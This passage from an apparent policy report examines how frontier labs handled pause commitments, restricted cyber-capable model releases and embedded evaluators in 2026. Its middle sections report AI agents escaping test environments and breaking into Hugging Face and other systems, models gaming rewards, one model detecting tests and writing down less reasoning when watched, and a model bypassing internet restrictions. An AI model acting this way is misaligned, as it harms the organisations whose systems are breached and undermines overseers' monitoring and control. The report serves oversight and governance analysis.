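Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when a lab would lose a lot by pausing, because otherwise the lab needs no rule to make it stop. If competition cancels the promise, it will probably lapse when rivals are close, which is when the lab is most tempted to take a risk.

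Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends going ahead will attract less attention. They were less worried because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, who directs the testing organisation METR, liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit accepts a series of small increases in risk and never reaches an obvious point to stop.

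People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. The employee who led the rewrite said that a voluntary pause had never been one of the main aims of such policies, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic had promoted the commitment in 2023 and urged other labs to copy it, so people had good reason to believe the company.

Anthropic credits its old policy with the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Critics can take this as evidence that a firm promise works. The employee who led the policy's rewrite attributed the filters mostly to a public goal that managers would be embarrassed to miss. If that is right, the Roadmap might work nearly as well. The old policy combined a public goal with the threat of a pause, so its record cannot show which of them mattered.

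A lab that loosens its rules may also encourage others to do the same. Eleven other companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, and Williams and Freund say many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They worry that these companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promise without its extra reporting. Labs do borrow from each other. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its choice of which dangers to track. A lab that wanted to add a clause about competitors could cite Anthropic, the company best known for caution, as an example, though this doesn't show that OpenAI copied its own clause from Anthropic.

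Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy more favourably. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. But they thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

### Two labs that wait for each other

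Suppose labs A and B have equally capable models, and each promises to pause only if the other does. They keep their promises whether they both pause or both continue. The outcome depends on what each lab does when it cannot tell what the other is doing.

| What each lab can see | Both pause unless they see the other racing | Both race unless they see the other pausing |
|---|---|---|
| **The other is pausing** | Both pause | Both pause |
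| **The other is racing** | Both race | Both race |
| **It cannot tell** | Both pause | Both race |

Anthropic's policy of 2024 and 2025 was closer to the middle column, because it called for strong safeguards by default, with an exception if a rival was careless. Version 3.0 is closer to the last column. The difference matters because labs keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

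Demanding strong evidence can also make a lab too reluctant to pause. In the earlier game where slowing helps only if both labs do it, a joint pause is worth 8 points to each lab, pausing alone loses 3 and racing alone gains 3. If *q* is the chance that B pauses, A gets 11*q* − 3 on average by pausing and 3*q* by racing, so pausing is better once *q* is above 37.5%. If A waits until it is 90% sure that B will pause, it will race whenever *q* is between 37.5% and 90%, even though pausing has the higher average payoff. If five rivals all have to be careful and their choices are independent, A would need to be about 98% sure of each one to be 90% sure of them all.

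But a lab that promises to pause only if its rivals do can give them a reason to pause, which an unconditional promise cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, labs A and B each get 4 points if both pause and nothing if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 5. If A will pause whatever happens, B does best by racing. If A will resume as soon as it catches B racing, B gets 4 points by pausing, 5 by racing unnoticed, and nothing if A catches it in time. B then does better on average by racing only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If racing alone were worth 12 points, that chance would have to be at least two in three to deter B. The labs therefore have a reasonable case for making pauses collective, provided they can check on each other.

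The rules about competitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set no common threshold or starting date, and they give neither lab a right to inspect the other. Anthropic's Risk Reports might reassure a rival, but Anthropic can't learn anything about the rival from them.

By this report's grades, Anthropic rejected, with reasons, a pause that it would have to make alone, endorsed stronger industry-wide rules in words, and adopted its narrower promises to delay as rules it can revoke. OpenAI kept a unilateral halt at the critical level, also as a rule it can revoke, but left itself room to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. In practice, this moved the labs away from unilateral pauses before a collective pause existed to replace them. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

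## April to September 2026: Restricted releases, incidents in testing and pauses in training

Six weeks after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it kept a new model from the public. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. Between then and September, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and the labs stopped parts of their training and testing. In September, OpenAI put limits on one of its own models.

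### Restricting a whole model or some of its abilities

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. By August, limited access had become a standing arrangement for such models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), ordinary customers used models such as Claude Fable 5 with filters that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, while selected partners had Claude Mythos 5 without them.

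Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in April that Anthropic had not compared its model with existing automated security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that withholding a model even from independent evaluators makes the company look responsible while stopping experts from checking its claims. Another expert in the piece thought the claims were substantial. Anthropic could answer Khlaaf without a public release by letting outsiders test its models and publish their findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did test Mythos 5 and reported an unflattering finding about it in August.

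OpenAI restricted some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the news that it would delay the release.

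On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. OpenAI at first reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that everyone else got stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned could interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

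The rollout began less than four weeks after the August warning, whereas GPT-2's staged release took nine months. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long its release was delayed.

### What the tests of Astra could show

OpenAI based its case for release largely on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests when testers tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also has other defences, including filters and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky.

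OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks in a simulation that let them cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Outside testers were less reassured and could not say whether Astra was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that, about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If this second-hand account is right, it helps explain why the testers could not reach a conclusion.

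Suppose OpenAI ran 100 of the cheating tests and Astra never cheated. Taken at face value, this would make a true cheating rate above about 3% unlikely. If Astra recognised half of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 would be informative, and the upper limit on the cheating rate would rise to about 6%. If it recognised all of them and behaved well for that reason, the result would not be evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Tests with an obvious temptation to cheat may also be easier to recognise than most.

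The missing reasoning is also a problem after release, because one of OpenAI's safeguards is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. The monitor can't read reasoning that Astra doesn't write down.

### Incidents that release rules did not cover

Restricting releases would not have prevented the summer's main incidents, because they happened during tests. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

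Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's investigation, that the research model was mainly responsible. The agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI found evidence that its training may have encouraged some of the behaviour.

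OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which its models attacked a real website that they mistook for part of an exercise. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

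The Hugging Face attack showed that models could get through a barrier, but there was none in Anthropic's three cases, where the testers had told the models they were offline. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that they were online, and that they were too willing to do harm while pursuing a narrow task.

To test one possible cause, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, it did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is decent evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more dangerous in other ways, but it doesn't establish that cheating caused the real incidents.

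OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and it rated no model as Critical until Astra. The requirement therefore did not apply to either of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack. If that is right, it already had the necessary protection but was not using it where the attack began. Evaluators have a reason to leave such safeguards off, since they can't measure a model's full abilities if filters block its attempts. Anthropic's models were also running without cyber safeguards so that testers could evaluate them. This complicates conditional pauses, which rely on tests of dangerous abilities, because such a test can itself cause harm.

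Both labs also monitored their tests less closely than readers might expect from their release rules. OpenAI did not monitor every training run or internal use in which a model had tools. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A rule based on behaviour might have stopped the work sooner than one based on ability. In a July post about a new model, OpenAI said that earlier models would stop when they reached the limits of a test environment, while this one often kept looking for ways around them. A lab could treat that as a reason to pause, but it would need to choose the trigger carefully to avoid pausing constantly over minor violations. The violations turned out to be common. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times'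 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's first round of pauses.

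| What stopped | Trigger | What continued | How long | Who decided, and who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** RL on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack | Other research and work on customer products | Two weeks | OpenAI; it announced no outside check on the pause |
| **OpenAI:** its largest planned RL run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August; OpenAI gave no starting date | OpenAI; no outside check announced |
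| **OpenAI:** internal work on Astra that lacked new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Astra work that met the new standard | From 7 August, with each task resuming when it met the standard | OpenAI; no outside check announced |
| **Anthropic:** outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Other kinds of evaluation | Over by 31 August | Anthropic; outside evaluators could see that their own tests had stopped |
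| **Anthropic:** higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | The same incidents | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold on 31 August | Anthropic; no outside check announced |
| **OpenAI:** training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Work on less capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | OpenAI; no outside check announced |
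| **OpenAI:** release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards | OpenAI did not say whether staff could use it | Still on hold on 18 November | OpenAI; the public can see only that it has not come out |

The September pause began with a small incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the run failed to stop automatically, and that staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's August procedure, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September there was confusion about whether they should have stopped the run at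 all.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. After it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted a company statement that gave the figure of 11 days. That count evidently starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. OpenAI later extended the pause to its other top models, by 26 September at the latest, so the wider pause lasted between 5 and 11 days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had reached the internet.

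Outsiders had more chance to examine the incidents than the pauses. By early September, OpenAI had published METR's independent review of the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic was still planning an independent review, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

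### Whether these were conditional pauses

The critics who proposed conditional pauses in 2023 wanted labs to set in advance the conditions for stopping and resuming. OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes closest to this. The company had already defined the Critical level, and it acted when it could no longer rule that level out. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

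But OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls, although its framework promised to halt all further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating on 7 August. Even so, it was working out the new security requirements during the pause, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was also rewriting the framework. A lab that sets its conditions for resuming after it has stopped can choose ones it expects to meet soon.

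The two-week RL pause and Anthropic's pauses were triggered by incidents rather than capability thresholds, and came after other organisations had already suffered unauthorised access to their systems. OpenAI says its summer pause carried out a commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would be unacceptably risky. That commitment ought to apply before an attack, but in July OpenAI recognised the risk too late.

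Anthropic had taken some precautions earlier. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped making changes to its main RL tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system for checking them. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. This was closer to prevention than the pauses in the table, but Anthropic had no published rule requiring it.

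OpenAI's September pause had some features of a conditional pause, even though an incident started it. The training run had a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead. One of its assumptions was that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run and published two conditions for resuming it: confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. Those tests revealed several more ways for agents to escape, which OpenAI says it fixed.

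The September incident also suggests that OpenAI had resumed too readily in August. It restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. A model got past the restrictions 23 days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI's security upgrades since July had proved insufficient. OpenAI's monitoring did catch the model, however, and no serious harm seems to have followed.

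None of these pauses required another lab to stop. In July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, find some and pause its own work. This resembled the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed, but Anthropic paused because of what it found in its own tests, and no agreement required it to. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

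Anthropic acknowledged that its own precautions were different from an industry-wide slowdown, which it said would require coordination with government and a way to verify compliance. It wanted such a mechanism "as soon as possible", and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter from lab employees asking for one.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or time this took. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored. At that rate, a lab that used 40% of its compute to run models and monitored all of that activity would need extra compute equal to 8% of its total. The monitoring would keep using this compute after a pause ended.

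Anthropic's largest reported sacrifice came before the July incidents. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and took some researchers off training. Each team stayed on this work until it met set goals, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic had noticed that its defences were not keeping up with its growing use of AI agents, but it admits the effort overlooked evaluations, where the July incidents occurred.

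It is hard to tell how much ground either lab lost to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back work in August, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. Labs elsewhere, including those in China, had a chance to gain on both.

Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the slowdown. The labs might have wanted to shut out competitors, control their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of compute. They may well have had several motives, but a compute shortage alone does not convincingly explain the summer pauses, because both labs had just discovered break-ins by their own models and needed to secure their systems.

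By this report's grades, both labs made real sacrifices, though no outside body could hold them to their decisions. The clearest commercial sacrifice may be OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra's release does not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model. In its November post, OpenAI partly addressed this by requiring a safety review before a model moves from closed research to employees' practical work, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI carries out these reviews itself. Its board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee the decisions, but OpenAI did not promise that the committee would examine each one.

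## June to October 2026: Lab staff and chief executives ask for a slower pace

Each pause in the summer of 2026 was one lab's decision about its own work. Over the same months, lab staff, and eventually chief executives, asked for a way to slow the whole field. Their requests became more specific between June and October, but almost none came with a commitment to build anything more slowly.

### Two requests from Anthropic in June

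In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If other leading developers did so and could prove it, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) took this to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt its most lucrative products. That is a generous reading, because Anthropic said what it expected to do but did not promise to do it.

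Anthropic said that a pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge. No such arrangement existed, so Anthropic did not have to do anything yet. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already made some delays depend on evidence that rivals were being careful. In the June essay, Anthropic asked for a way to get that evidence.

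Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a US law that would treat frontier models like airliners, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter the deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

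This was a big change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had wanted California to have much less power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei said nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty for cybersecurity. His explanation is reasonable, though California's SB 1047 had let developers write their own safety plans and so depended less on legislators guessing correctly. Amodei thought models might eventually need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but did not think they needed them yet.

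### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that society might need more time. They also said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

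The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Signing did not commit them to anything in their own work.

The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, published its text. IFP, a think tank, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

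One observer compared the letter's signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of 28 July. These figures are rough, and they don't measure the views of the other 96% of the three labs' staff. Many may not have seen the letter, and some probably worked in sales or accounts. The signatories' seniority is better evidence that the worry was common among people who know the technology well.

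The signatories differed on how likely a slowdown was to be needed. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter therefore shows broad support for being able to slow down, but much less about when signatories think that should happen.

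Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so this report grades both as having endorsed the request in words. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI had used the same phrase about independent review shortly before the 2023 pause letter, and the pause letter replied that the point had come.

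Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thought the letter far too soft. The signatories wrote that a better future was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing would have to close it. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" would contain a system that was rapidly making itself smarter. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought the drafters had been vague on purpose because blunter wording would have lost signatures. He was probably right about that, although a government official could easily read the letter as a request for better computer security.

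### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development across the industry since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This was his own worry rather than a measured forecast, but he thought every lab should act as if the July attack had happened to it.

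He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

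Amodei writes in bold type in his essay that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models, but Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a lab can take without slowing down at all. He calls this step the key one because rivals will not trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. That order is sensible, but it left Anthropic free to train as fast as before until it reached an agreement with other labs.

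Most of the slowing would come in the second step. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that labs might limit the compute they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it was well aligned before developing it further. This is close to the conditional pause of 2023, except that all the labs would adopt the same one.

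Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the day the essay appeared. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that industry and governments should write a shared safety standard, and Amodei said much the same by video, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested early in the year that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

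On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement covered how companies supervise themselves rather than how fast they develop AI.

### Objections from both sides

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, objects that plans like Amodei's restrict deployment when governments need to restrict development. This is a strong objection to his June proposal, which would let the government block a model's release. That power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

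The objection applies less to the September plan, because evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, and the second step could limit training directly. But the limits on training depended on an agreement that did not exist, and without one, rules on release would not restrict how labs used their models internally.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Compulsory tests could favor the largest labs. If the tests cost $20 million per model, a lab that spends $1 billion on a model can absorb them far more easily than one that spends $100 million. A threshold based on compute would spare most small companies, but could still burden a serious new competitor. A limit on the speed of progress is harder to explain as capture, since it would hold back the leaders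 most if laggards remained free to catch up. But if the limit bound everyone, it could protect the leaders' position.

A simpler complaint is that the labs are asking government to stop work they could stop themselves. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter answered that the letter asked for something the labs could not do alone. That is true of a slowdown across the field but less convincing for short delays, since OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for weeks in August without an agreement. Labs that say they cannot slow down usually mean that they are unwilling to accept what they would lose.

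According to Mowshowitz, some people regard even preparing for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny. The worry deserves an answer, because a body able to detect and stop AI training anywhere would have a lot of power. Amodei wanted the blocking power in his June proposal to cover only his four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those limits would reassure people only if they were written into the law.

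### What embedded evaluators can see and say

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Outside testers had usually examined particular models for a short time, whereas an embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, see how managers decide to use it, and ask staff what worries them.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how little outside researchers can do in a short visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The three had at most 18 working days between them, compared with roughly 500 for six people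 over four months.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices. Embedded evaluators have no such authority behind them, and so far the labs choose them and often pay them.

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in the public trusting these models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

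Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from the outside evaluator METR had started to receive access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the six-person team has company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic still generally tries to share the design when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work.

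The difficult part of the negotiations was what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can still insist on removing passages in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal as long as it does not reveal the missing text.

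Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, but some material may be removed, which they can dispute. A lab could therefore announce many "independent evaluators" while allowing very few to publish freely.

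OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also expects to test the monitoring of OpenAI's models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.
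- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms, under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The table compares Apollo's position with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
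|---|---|---|
| **What the team sees** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **What the lab can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model design | Anything too difficult or insecure to share, or covered by intellectual property |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team | Freely with approved staff; with others, only after involving OpenAI |
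| **Publishing** | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow removals | OpenAI may ask for removals, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Stopping a model** | No such power announced | No such power announced |

The rule on conversations will probably keep some OpenAI engineers quiet, because those who are not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. If an engineer did tell Apollo that, for example, staff had switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

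Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is smaller than the one METR proposed in October.

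In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had picked credible organisations for worthwhile work, but on terms that did not meet Altman's pledge. The terms do seem to fall short, since a company would not normally tell a new safety researcher which colleagues to talk to. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord but did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

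Neither lab has announced that an evaluator can stop a training run, internal use or a release. Evaluators can influence a lab by telling the public, or a regulator, that it is not doing what it claims. This could be quite effective in California, where a company that breaks its published safety framework may have to pay a penalty. But a dangerous model could do damage before anyone publishes a report. By this report's grades, Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators as a rule it can revoke, and OpenAI adopted a narrower version.

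### Who else could block a model

The US government had already blocked models, without the kind of law that Amodei wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because they thought its abilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. The administration thus had an external veto, but used it with few rules and little transparency. As a result, neither the labs nor the public could easily predict when it would act or judge whether it had acted well.

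The White House Accord adds no veto. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and independent assessment of those controls, but no court can enforce the agreement. It may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggested that political pressure had forced OpenAI to bring in assessors. A company may hesitate to break a public promise to a president, at least while that president cares about it.

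The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But these powers concern models on the European market, and it is much less clear that they cover a model an American lab uses only for its own research.

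Illinois went a little beyond California with SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers. An auditor can reveal that a company is not following its own safety plan, which helps officials and customers decide how to respond. Amodei, whose company supported the bill, groups it with transparency laws and treats the power to block a model as a further step.

Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could write better tests than any single lab and apply them to every lab. It could stop a release only if a government, or enough large customers, required its approval.

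An attorney general can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit might change how OpenAI works, but it is a slow way to stop a dangerous model.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

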